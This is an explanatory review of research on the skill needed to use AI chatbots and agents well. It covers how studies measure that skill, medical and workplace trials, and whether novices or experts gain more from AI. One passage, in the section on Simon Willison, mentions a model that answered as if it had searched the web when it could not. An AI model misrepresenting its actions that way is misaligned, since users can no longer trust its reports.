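# How hard is it to use AI tools well? Skill, expertise and the effects of training

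## What does it mean to use an AI tool well?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to instructions. Most of it runs on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text. The best-known products are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The user writes an instruction, or prompt, in ordinary language and can attach documents. According to the US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, published in February 2026, the same input can produce different outputs, and an output can sound confident but be wrong.

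An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, between a person's instructions. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes how they usually work. A control program sends the language model the user's prompt and a history of the actions so far and their results. The model outputs the next action, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. The control program carries it out, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. The user may see only the end result of dozens of actions, whereas a chatbot user reads each answer before anything happens in the world.

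People don't need to know a programming language to use either kind of tool, yet they get very different results with the same one. Researchers have studied why this happens, who gains most, and whether training closes the gap. Their experiments are easy to misread without a few definitions.

### The four parts of tool skill

Tool skill is the ability to choose tasks for an AI tool, instruct it, steer it and check its output. There is no agreed list of its components. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how people learn these tools at work, reviewed the existing frameworks and concluded that the understanding of which skills people need is still evolving.

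Two published schemes come close to the division used here. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), developed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists delegation (deciding whether, when and how to use AI), description (explaining the goal), discernment (assessing what comes back) and diligence (taking responsibility for the use). In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) object that "description" combines two acts that happen at different times: setting out the task before the model has produced anything, and correcting the model afterwards. A person can spot a flaw but request a correction too vague to fix it, or correct energetically while working toward the wrong target, and a teacher would want to tell these problems apart. So far Apartsin and Aperstein have tested their scheme only on AI models playing students, so it remains to be shown that real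 people can have one of these skills without the others. The distinction is still useful, and adding the decision to delegate gives four parts: choosing the task, specifying it, steering the work and checking the result.

Suppose an office manager at a small manufacturer has to summarize a 40-page warehousing contract for a director, who will decide on Friday whether to renew it.

She first has to choose which tasks to give the tool. Condensing a long document that she can attach is a reasonable job for a language model, but judging whether the price is fair depends on local rates that aren't in the contract. Her firm may also not allow confidential papers in the tool at all. The choice is harder than it looks, because what a person finds difficult is a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports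 a 2023 experiment with management consultants. It describes the uneven boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly. This boundary moves with each new model, so what a user learned about it last year may be out of date.

Then she has to specify the task. "Summarize this contract" will probably get her a competent but generic summary. She does better to explain that a director will use it to decide on renewal, that it must cover payment, renewal, termination and liability, and that each statement needs a clause number beside it. She should also attach last year's amendment letter, which changed the notice period, because careful wording can't make up for leaving it out.

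The first draft has a page on definitions and two lines on termination, so she steers the model. "Make it better" would not specify what to change, so she writes, "Cut the definitions, list every date by which we have to act, and quote the clause on early termination." Steering an agent also means deciding beforehand which files it may open, and stopping it when it heads the wrong way.

Last, she checks the summary. According to it, the firm can leave on sixty days' notice, but clause 14 allows that only after the second year. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, plant omissions like this one, as well as unsupported additions, in the drafts they use to test people, because published studies find both common in machine-written summaries. If the manager forwards the summary without checking it, she is over-relying on the tool, which means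 accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the user could have done better without it, in this case by reading clause 14. The opposite fault is to distrust good output and redo it all by hand, which wastes the tool. Researchers use the term calibrated reliance for trust that matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand.

People who put more effort into directing an AI tool do not necessarily put more into checking its output. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When a conversation produced a document, code or another finished product, users were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format but 3.7 points less likely to check facts. The drop in fact-checking may partly reflect checks made outside the chat, such as a manager comparing a summary with a paper copy on her desk.

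### Tool skill and domain expertise

Our manager can compare a summary with the clauses it cites. A contracts lawyer would also notice that the firm has promised to cover the warehouse's losses without limit, a risk the manager might miss even after rereading the sentence. The lawyer has domain expertise, which is knowledge of the task's subject, such as law or accounting, rather than of the AI tool. But she might type a one-line prompt, get a poor answer and give up on the tool.

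Of the four parts, checking probably depends most on domain expertise. Apartsin and Aperstein predict that skill at judging output will transfer between fields less readily than skill at setting out a task, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) suggests that skill with AI is partly distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. The study used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models from 2024. Separate scores for each person's ability alone and ability with AI predicted their answers substantially better than a single score did. In the group whose solo ability the researchers could measure most precisely, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, with a plausible range from 0.48 to 0.79. Squaring a correlation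 gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so even at 0.79, ability alone would account for about 62 percent of the variation in ability with AI.

So the two overlap a good deal but are distinct. The result applies only loosely to the lawyer, however, because answering a physics question unaided differs from having twenty years of practice. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, similarly distinguish prior knowledge from what they call AI Interaction Competence. Peh and colleagues separate the two by putting every fact the work needs into the test materials, so that knowing the job gives no advantage. Ordinary workplaces and most experiments don't separate them this way. When researchers report that "experienced" workers gained more or less from AI, the reader has to check whether they mean experience with the job or with the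 tool.

### What the studies measure

Time is the easiest result to record and probably the easiest to misread. A person who sends off the AI's output unread will finish first, so Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score. Using AI can also shift work from one person to another. If the manager saves an hour but the director spends two sorting out the notice period, a study of managers alone will show a gain even though the two together lost an hour.

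Researchers usually measure quality by having graders mark the work against a set of criteria. Graders respond to polish, which AI output has, so the grades are only as reliable as the graders' ability to judge the content separately from the writing. In the consulting experiment, graders rated the reasoning of AI users as more coherent even where the recommendation was wrong.

Counting errors avoids some of this if the task has a right answer. But a test that counts only the mistakes a person catches rewards someone who distrusts everything. Peh and colleagues argue that a fair test must also include surprising but true statements, and penalize people for "correcting" them.

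Task completion, the share of the work that people finish, has a different weakness: the AI may have finished it alone. Peh and colleagues formalize this with what they call the AI floor, written *c*, the chance that someone passes a task with no skill at all, for instance by pasting it into the tool and sending back the reply. If *F* is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, and everyone who cannot do it falls back on copying, the chance of passing is

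*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

When *c* is close to 1, everybody passes and the result measures the model. When *c* is one half, a task of middling difficulty for the person gives only a third as much information about that person as it otherwise would. These researchers are developing a commercial test of AI skill, so they have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, but the formula is a standard one that test designers have long used to allow for guessing. Quality grades have the same problem, because if the model alone earns an 8 out of 10, skilled and unskilled users will get similar grades.

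Self-report is easy to collect, and surveys can reach far more people than an experiment can, but self-report measures what people believe about their speed or skill. Many instruments still depend on it. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance.

### Three comparisons

Much of the confusion about training comes from treating three comparisons as one. Let *Y* be a group's average result on the researchers' chosen measure. *Y*₀ is the result for people with no AI tool, *Y*ₐ for people with the tool but no training, and *Y*ₐₜ for people with both.

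| Comparison | Notation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Access without training against no access | *Y*ₐ − *Y*₀ | The access effect for untrained users |
| Access with training against access without training | *Y*ₐₜ − *Y*ₐ | The training effect |
| Access with training against no access | *Y*ₐₜ − *Y*₀ | Access and training together |

In a hypothetical example, graders mark contract summaries out of 100. People without AI average 50, untrained people with AI average 62, and trained people with AI average 65. The tool and the training together add 15 points, but only 3 of those come from the training. A company that hands out software licenses and runs a workshop in the same week will see the 15-point gain and may well credit it to the workshop.

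Only *Y*ₐₜ − *Y*ₐ isolates the training effect, and many trials cannot supply it. Researchers often give every participant a short tutorial before the work begins, for the sensible reason that they do not want people fumbling with an unfamiliar program. That leaves them without a group of untrained users, and no later statistical adjustment can recover *Y*ₐ from data that nobody collected. The consulting experiment is more useful here than most, because it had all three groups. Nor does anything guarantee that the training effect is positive. A course can teach people to trust a tool too much, in which case *Y*ₐₜ falls below *Y*ₐ. (With time or errors as the measure the signs flip, since lower is better.)

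### Chance, spread and missing people

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people or tasks to conditions by chance. Each condition then gets roughly equal numbers of keen users, fast readers and people having a bad week, and the balance improves as the groups get larger. If the results differ by more than chance can explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the condition.

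Anand and Idan ran a trial of this kind with 179 university students, who spent three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, scored from 0 to 1, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 and the other group 0.48. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores vary between students, which helps in judging whether a gap of 0.08 is large. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The SDs in this trial were 0.26 and 0.23, so the gap was roughly a third of an SD. On a bell curve, that would put the average ChatGPT student ahead of about 63 percent of the other group. Expressing effects in SDs allows a rough comparison between an exam scored from 0 to 1 and a report that graders marked from 1 to 10.

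Any such estimate would come out a little differently with another set of students. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: if researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Suppose the 3-point training effect in the invented example had an interval from −2 to 8. The data would then be compatible with a useless course and also with one more than twice as good as the estimate. Researchers would report "no significant effect", which readers often take to mean that the course did nothing. (The range that Riedl and Weidmann give for their correlation is a credible interval, a close relative that comes from a different school of statistics.)

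Random assignment balances the groups only at the start. In the trial by Anand and Idan, 20 students in the group without ChatGPT dropped out before the final exam, compared with 9 in the group with it, and the analysis covers only those who stayed. If the dropouts were mostly struggling students, their absence made the group without ChatGPT look stronger than it was, and the true benefit of ChatGPT was larger than 0.08. If they were mostly able students, the true benefit was smaller. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those left out.

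The problem is usually worse without random assignment, because people choose whether to use AI and for which tasks. The conversations Anthropic analyzed came only from people who already used Claude and stayed for several exchanges, and the company expects early adopters to be overrepresented among them. Training records have the same weakness. Employees who volunteer for an AI course are probably already more interested in the tools than their colleagues, and anyone who simply compares the two groups afterwards will count that interest as an effect of the course.

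## Is access to a capable model enough?

If competent use comes naturally, a company that wants its staff to benefit from AI needs to do little more than buy licenses. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has come close to making this argument. He told an audience in Taipei that "everyone is a programmer now" because people just have to say something to the computer (Fortune, 2023). By 2025 he was calling AI the "great equalizer" (Shibu, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned*). Huang has a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

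Older software required exact commands, and a misplaced comma could stop a program from running. A language model tolerates typos and half-finished sentences, can answer a vague request with a question, and often infers correctly what the user meant. In The Decoder's *Prompt engineering is "a bug, not a feature"*, Logan Kilpatrick, then OpenAI's developer relations manager, said that prompting is the same skill as communicating well with people. He said special wording sometimes improved results by five percent, but he expected good results to eventually take a tenth of the effort, with AI systems filling in the detail of the prompt. Acar, in *AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future*, also expected future models to understand ordinary language better and so to need less careful instruction. On this view, much of what people learn about prompting today compensates for limitations that later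 models won't have.

Simon Willison, a programmer who develops the open-source data tool Datasette, has argued for years that language models are harder to use well than they look. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, called them "chainsaws disguised as kitchen knives". A chat window looks simple, but nothing in it shows the user which requests will go wrong. Whether an answer is right depends on the question, the phrasing and whether the training text covered the subject, and the companies keep that text secret. The products also differ in ways a newcomer can't see. In December 2024, ChatGPT offered one model that could search the web and another, o1, that could not but would answer as if it had when a user asked it to. Willison compared this to sitting a first-time computer user at a Linux command line. He saw some people trying to win arguments with ChatGPT screenshots,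 while better-informed people had given up on the tools because they couldn't see the use of anything so unreliable.

In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, Willison (2025) says that most of the craft of programming with language models lies in managing the context, which is all the text in the current conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. Someone who doesn't know this may keep arguing with the model in a conversation that has gone bad, when opening a new one would often fix the problem. It also helps to know that a model's training data stops at a certain date, so it may not cover recent changes to the software the model is writing for, and that a poor first answer is a normal starting point. None of this is hard to grasp once somebody explains it, but Willison complains that there is very little guidance and that the right habits don't come naturally to everyone.

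Some of the details are out of date. By August 2026 Willison was writing about coding agents, and he described the key skill as instructing them confidently and then verifying that they had made the changes correctly. So he thinks the difficulty has shifted from handling the quirks of chatbots toward specifying work and checking it. But he is one expert writing from his own experience, and experts can misjudge how hard their skill is for other people.

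The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kilpatrick and Acar focus mostly on how to word prompts, while Willison focuses on what information to give the model and which of its answers to believe. A trial can help settle which matters more, provided the researchers also measure how well the model does without a user.

### Patients who leave things out

As before, *Y*ₐ is the average result of untrained people with AI. Let *M* be the model's score when researchers give it the complete task themselves. A person with the tool could usually score close to *M* by pasting in the same task and submitting the reply. So if access were enough, *Y*ₐ should be at least *M*. If it is lower, some of what the model can do is not reaching people's final answers.

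In a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked on medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios (*M*), while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent (*Y*ₐ). According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and their users did no better than a control group without AI (*Y*₀).

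To identify the right condition with a model's help, a user normally has to give the model enough information, the model has to name the condition, and the user has to notice that suggestion and believe it. Suppose 60 percent of users supply enough information, the model then names the condition 95 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the users who see the right suggestion accept it. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 34 percent (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6). The two 60 percent figures are invented, but the example shows that overall success can be far below the model's 95 percent even if no user behaves very foolishly.

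Researchers who test a model alone leave out what a user has to do before and after the model answers. The text they paste in already contains the facts that matter, because somebody who knew the answer wrote it. Hua and colleagues call the distance between a vague complaint and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

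This complicates Kilpatrick's comparison. Prompting may well resemble talking to a person, but a doctor interviews the patient. The patient doesn't need to know that her sore calf, long car ride and contraceptive pill are related, because the doctor will ask about them. A user who can write in plain language doesn't have to learn a syntax, but she still has to know what is worth mentioning unless the model asks.

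Newer models do not always ask for the details a patient leaves out. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tried four physician-written cases on three of them, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each case opened with a short, innocent-sounding message and disclosed the danger later. Nine of the twelve first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Eight of the twelve did include at least three questions relevant to urgency, sometimes in the same message as the advice, but a patient who feels sick may stop reading once the advice sounds reasonable. One vomiting patient thought he had food poisoning, but he had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. None of the first replies to him asked about chronic illness or regular medication. The models did best when the opening message already sounded alarming. All three put emergency warnings first for the patient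 who wrote "chest hurt".

Hua and colleagues then added a short standing instruction to ask questions before giving advice. Instances of premature advice fell from nine to zero, and all twelve first replies contained at least three relevant questions. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Four hand-picked cases, each run once per model and condition, don't show how often this happens in practice. They do show that a developer can do part of a skilled user's job by writing a few lines that the patient never sees.

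Some of the loss would remain even if patients told the models everything. Kanhere and Narasimhan (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models conversations between nurses and emergency patients in stages and had the models rate the urgency at five points. No layperson was deciding what to type, yet every model did worse at every point than it did on completed records. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ratings and 0 is chance agreement, three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 and the best model scored 0.295. The models extracted relevant facts from the later turns, but they gave the correct rating a lower probability as the conversation went on.

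A language model generated 425 of the 475 conversations, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If the pattern holds, part of the gap in the trial by Bean and colleagues may come from how the models handle facts they receive a few at a time. A knowledgeable user could perhaps get around this by collecting the facts and starting again with a full description, much as Willison recommends for programming, but a worried patient is unlikely to think of it.

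### Doctors with GPT-4

The public's ignorance of medicine might explain all this, so a study of physicians is a useful comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians in late 2023. They randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their normal reference sources, and half to use the normal sources only. Each physician had an hour for up to six difficult cases, adapted from real patients, that included the history, examination and laboratory results. The important facts were already on the page, so knowing what to tell the model was much less of an obstacle. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

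The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent.

For the model "alone" result, the researchers developed a prompt over several rounds, following established principles of prompt design, and submitted it with each case and its questions. *M* in this trial is therefore the score of a skilled user who left the model's answer unchanged. Seven of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had never used a language model or had used one only once, so the 16-point gap between 76 and 92 could reflect skill with the tool. Goh and colleagues suggested that training clinicians in prompting might help.

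But nobody has shown that prompting was the cause. Physicians who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from access, with an interval from −7 to 16, and less frequent users gained nothing measurable. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that experience may have made no difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other possible causes, such as doctors sticking with their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions, and points out that the trial tested none of them. The review also notes that the interval for the main result rules out a large benefit from access but does not rule out a modest one.

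Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the same gap by changing the software. They used the same cases and marking scheme, with a customized version of GPT-4. A facilitator showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case. One group consulted the model from the start. The other group first wrote down their own answers and pasted those in too, and the model then listed agreements and disagreements. The first group averaged 85 percent and the second 82, compared with 75 for the answers the second group gave before seeing any AI output. The model alone averaged 87 (the abstract gives 90), and the physicians' scores were not significantly lower.

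These physicians needed very little tool skill. Of the 43 in the second group, 14 typed nothing beyond the required material, and all 14 still revised their answers after reading the model's. A fixed workflow specified the task for them and handled some of the checking. This is probably the best evidence in the medical literature for the view that AI tools are easy to use, although it suggests that people need a well-designed product as well as a capable model.

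The contrast with Goh and colleagues would be stronger if the trial had included a group with ordinary ChatGPT. Without one, it rests on two experiments a year apart. The physicians in the later trial were also more used to the technology. At least a third of each group used generative AI frequently, while only 16 percent in the earlier trial used a language model every week.

Ordinary access sometimes helps a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. On one case, about a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of students with the model got it right and none without it did. The students perhaps had fewer firm opinions that would lead them to reject a correct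 suggestion. Experienced doctors can benefit too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on open-ended questions about how to manage a patient. This trial began in the same month as the one by Goh and colleagues and used the same chatbot. So access to the same model can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task.

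### What happens on average

Researchers have pooled such experiments in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. Two quantities matter, and people often confuse them:

- Augmentation is another name for the access effect, *Y*ₐ − *Y*₀.
- Synergy, *Y*ₐ − max(*Y*₀, *M*), is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone.

If people score 60 alone, the model 80 alone and the two together 75, augmentation is 15 and synergy is −5. An employer whose only alternative is staff without AI will be happy with the 15-point gain, but scoring 5 points below the model alone is a reason to doubt that the staff are using the tool well.

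*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 studies and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 SD (interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than either alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. One plausible reason is that a person who is better than the tool can tell when to overrule it, while a weaker person overrules it at the wrong moments. Content creation was an exception to the average loss, with combinations showing gains, as *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) notes.

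That analysis is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of the systems in it were not generative AI. The same team has since built a self-updating analysis restricted to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Its October 2026 release pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 SD, but they trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 SD, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. That shortfall is about as large as the advantage ChatGPT gave students in Anand and Idan's exam trial.

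The synergy figure is less solid than the size of the database suggests. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and dropping the eight outliers among them shrinks the shortfall to 0.20 SD. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result for any particular job. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked 30 papers at each stage. The benchmark is also a little unfair, because picking the higher of two measured averages after the fact favors whichever side got lucky. A small negative synergy could therefore appear even if the people lost nothing by working with the AI. Still, the direction of the result has now held across two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

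Both augmentation and synergy were larger in experiments where people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing work as a hypothesis, because these experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. The result fits the idea that choosing what to delegate is a separate skill.

Better models won't necessarily close the gap. Suppose a new model raises *M* from 80 to 95 and its users' score from 75 to 82. The users gain 7 points, but their gap with the model grows from 5 points to 13. The 2026 analysis found a similar pattern, in which people gained more from AI when the AI alone was stronger than they were.

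But *M* overstates what a model could do by itself in most jobs. Experimenters give the model a fully specified task with the relevant facts attached. In an office, somebody first has to notice that there is a task, find the amendment letter and decide what the director needs to know.

### The reply that these models are old

GPT-4 was the leading model when Goh and colleagues ran their trial, and today's models are far more capable. AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so publication delays probably skew it toward older models too. Someone who thinks AI tools are easy to use well can fairly object that the evidence for difficulty comes from products that people have largely stopped using.

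Newer trials give that reply some support. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found that physicians with an AI assistant running during simulated consultations did not perform significantly differently from the AI alone. But the estimate is very imprecise, and the physicians' odds of success could have been anywhere from less than half the AI's to more than three times as high. Physicians without the assistant did not differ significantly from the AI either, so there may have been little gap to close.

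Two biology studies found different effects from giving beginners access to language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on difficult questions and coding exercises on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17, and they often roughly matched or exceeded the models working alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested beginners in a laboratory. They had access to every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 after its release partway through the study, but on the main outcome they did no better than beginners with only the internet. The difference may be that a question on a screen can go straight into the prompt, while a beginner at a laboratory bench has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it, as the patient had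 to.

At work, too, access to AI is more common than productive use. Farach and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, which sells one of the main workplace assistants, cite surveys from 2024 in which over 70 percent of knowledge workers had access to generative AI but only 20 to 30 percent reported regular productive use. They conclude that access is no longer the bottleneck. But low use doesn't prove low skill, since some people may have little work that suits the tool.

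The most direct test of the reply would be to repeat the trial by Bean and colleagues with current models, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat. A good version would give some participants an assistant instructed to ask questions before answering, with wording like that used by Hua and colleagues. If those participants scored nearly as well as the model does alone and the others did not, a developer could supply most of the missing skill.

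## Do novices or experts gain more from AI?

If Huang is right to call AI the "great equalizer", people who are weak at a job should gain more from it than strong ones. The medical trials hint at this, since access to a chatbot greatly raised rheumatology students' scores and barely changed those of practicing physicians. But those trials differed in many other ways. A better test is to give stronger and weaker people the same tool and work, then compare their gains.

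"Novice" in these tests usually means a new hire, a worker who scored poorly before getting the AI, or an adult with less schooling. It rarely means someone new to AI tools, so we can learn only a little from these tests about skill with the tools.

The arithmetic is the same in every case:

gap with AI = gap without AI + (stronger group's gain − weaker group's gain)

The gap narrows whenever the weaker group gains more, even if both groups gain. It can also narrow because the stronger group gets worse.

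### Weaker workers often gain more

The best-known example comes from customer support, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed the rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 agents. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents resolved roughly 30 to 34 percent more, while the rate for the most experienced agents hardly changed. This was a natural experiment, in which the company's rollout rather than random assignment determined when each agent got the tool.

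Noy and Zhang ran a randomized trial in which 444 college-educated professionals wrote short pieces such as press releases and emails. Everyone did a first task without AI, and half then got ChatGPT for a second. Access to ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations. According to *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), people who had done badly on the first task improved in both quality and speed, while those who had done well wrote faster with ChatGPT but no better.

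A low score on one short task is partly bad luck, so low scorers tend to do better next time with or without AI, an effect called regression to the mean. Noy and Zhang could allow for this because the low scorers without ChatGPT also got a second try.

Cui and co-authors ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more than experienced ones. In the consulting experiment, weaker performers also gained more than stronger ones (about 43 percent versus 17 percent).

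Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz also found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers, but only on some tasks. They had 59 law students draft a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, each student using GPT-4 for two of the four. Average grades changed little, from −0.07 points for the memo to +0.24 for the contract on a 4-point scale. Without GPT-4, students whose grades on other work differed by one point differed by 0.66 points on the complaint. With it, they differed by only 0.16. On the contract, the difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19. On the handbook and the memo, GPT-4 had almost no effect on quality and didn't narrow the gap.

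In this trial, GPT-4 did a good deal to even out the quality of the students' legal work but little to even out their speed. They finished between 12 and 32 percent faster with it, depending on the task, and the slow students saved about as much time as the fast ones. With only 59 students, the estimates are imprecise, and all of the students had watched about two hours of training videos beforehand.

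### Schooling and AI in Argentina

Most of these studies compare people in the same job, where employers have already screened out the weakest candidates. Cruces and colleagues wanted a wider range, so they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey panels in late 2025. They classed 520 as less educated, meaning they had finished high school but less than half of any further degree. The other 654 had completed more than half of one.

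Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. To reply, they had to read a report containing text, a figure and a table, answer three questions about what had gone wrong, and propose a solution. The report contained everything they needed. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant running on GPT-4.1, after a short tutorial on an unrelated exercise. Participants could earn supermarket gift cards worth up to about 18 US dollars for good answers. Content counted for two thirds of the score and writing for one third.

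The results below are in standard deviations, with the less educated group's average without AI set to zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Gain from AI | 1.242 | 0.834 | −0.408 |
| With AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |

AI access closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, reducing it from 0.548 to about 0.14. The gain from AI was 1.242 for less educated people and 0.834 for more educated people. Less educated people with the assistant also did far better than more educated people without it.

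The reported standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.65 SD for the narrowing of the gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval for the remaining gap is about −0.03 to 0.31 SD, so the more educated may have kept a modest advantage or almost none.

GPT-5-mini, an AI model, graded the answers, which could have introduced a bias toward AI prose. But two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated with the model's at above 0.9. The gains also went beyond better writing. The share of participants who correctly identified the root cause of the problem rose from about 50 to 84 percent among the less educated and from 65 to 88 percent among the more educated.

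The set-up made things easy for beginners. The researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant, so nobody could forget to attach it, and the task needed no specialist knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can make up for missing schooling when somebody else has supplied the context, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of missing expertise in law or accounting. On quite different tasks there may be no education gap to close, as Haslberger and co-authors found with a representative sample of working-age people in the UK.

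The chat logs help explain why the gap narrowed so much. Of the 562 people with access, 471 used the assistant for the task. The two education groups used it to a similar extent, both averaging almost three messages and asking for help with around 61 percent of the parts of the task. About two thirds of users simply told it to draft the reply.

More educated users prompted the AI somewhat differently. They gave more detailed guidance on how to reason about the problem (by 0.174 SD), were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific prompt, and were 7.5 points more likely to work through the task in a structured way. They also edited the AI's text more. Of all users, 64 percent submitted a reply that contained a full copy of that text, and the less educated were 10 points more likely to do so. These differences are small, and Cruces and colleagues treat them as associations.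 A person who understands the report better will probably both write a better prompt and edit the answer more sensibly, so the prompt may not be what improves the result.

Because participants copied so much, their scores may have measured GPT-4.1 more than the people using it, which is the AI floor problem that Peh and colleagues describe. As soon as participants had submitted their replies, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone three questions: one open question about the root cause and two multiple-choice questions about the report. Less educated people who had used the assistant for the task scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not had it. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.071 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between more and less educated people was 0.200 SD among those who had used the assistant and 0.300 SD among those who never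 had it.

The averages hide a difference among people who got a lot of help from the AI. Those who spent a long time on the task and those who spent little earned almost the same score for their replies (1.878 and 1.972 SD), but on the questions without AI, the slower people scored 0.732 and the faster ones 0.065. Nobody assigned people to work slowly, so the slower workers may simply have been more conscientious. The questions also came only minutes later and covered the same report, so they tested whether people had understood their own answers, not whether they could solve a new problem alone.

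### Studies in which stronger people gained more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a randomized trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could message a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp as often as they liked, and the other half got standard business guides. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent, according to the published version of the paper.

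The loss for weak performers is better established than the gain for strong performers. In the 2024 version, the 95 percent interval for weak performers ran from −0.15 to −0.03 SD, which excludes zero, while the interval for strong performers ran from −0.02 to 0.38 SD, which includes it.

Otis and colleagues looked hard for evidence that the strong performers asked better questions and found none. Strong and weak performers sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and got similar advice. A program trained to guess from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. In another planned test, the researchers found no sign that owners who had used ChatGPT before gained more.

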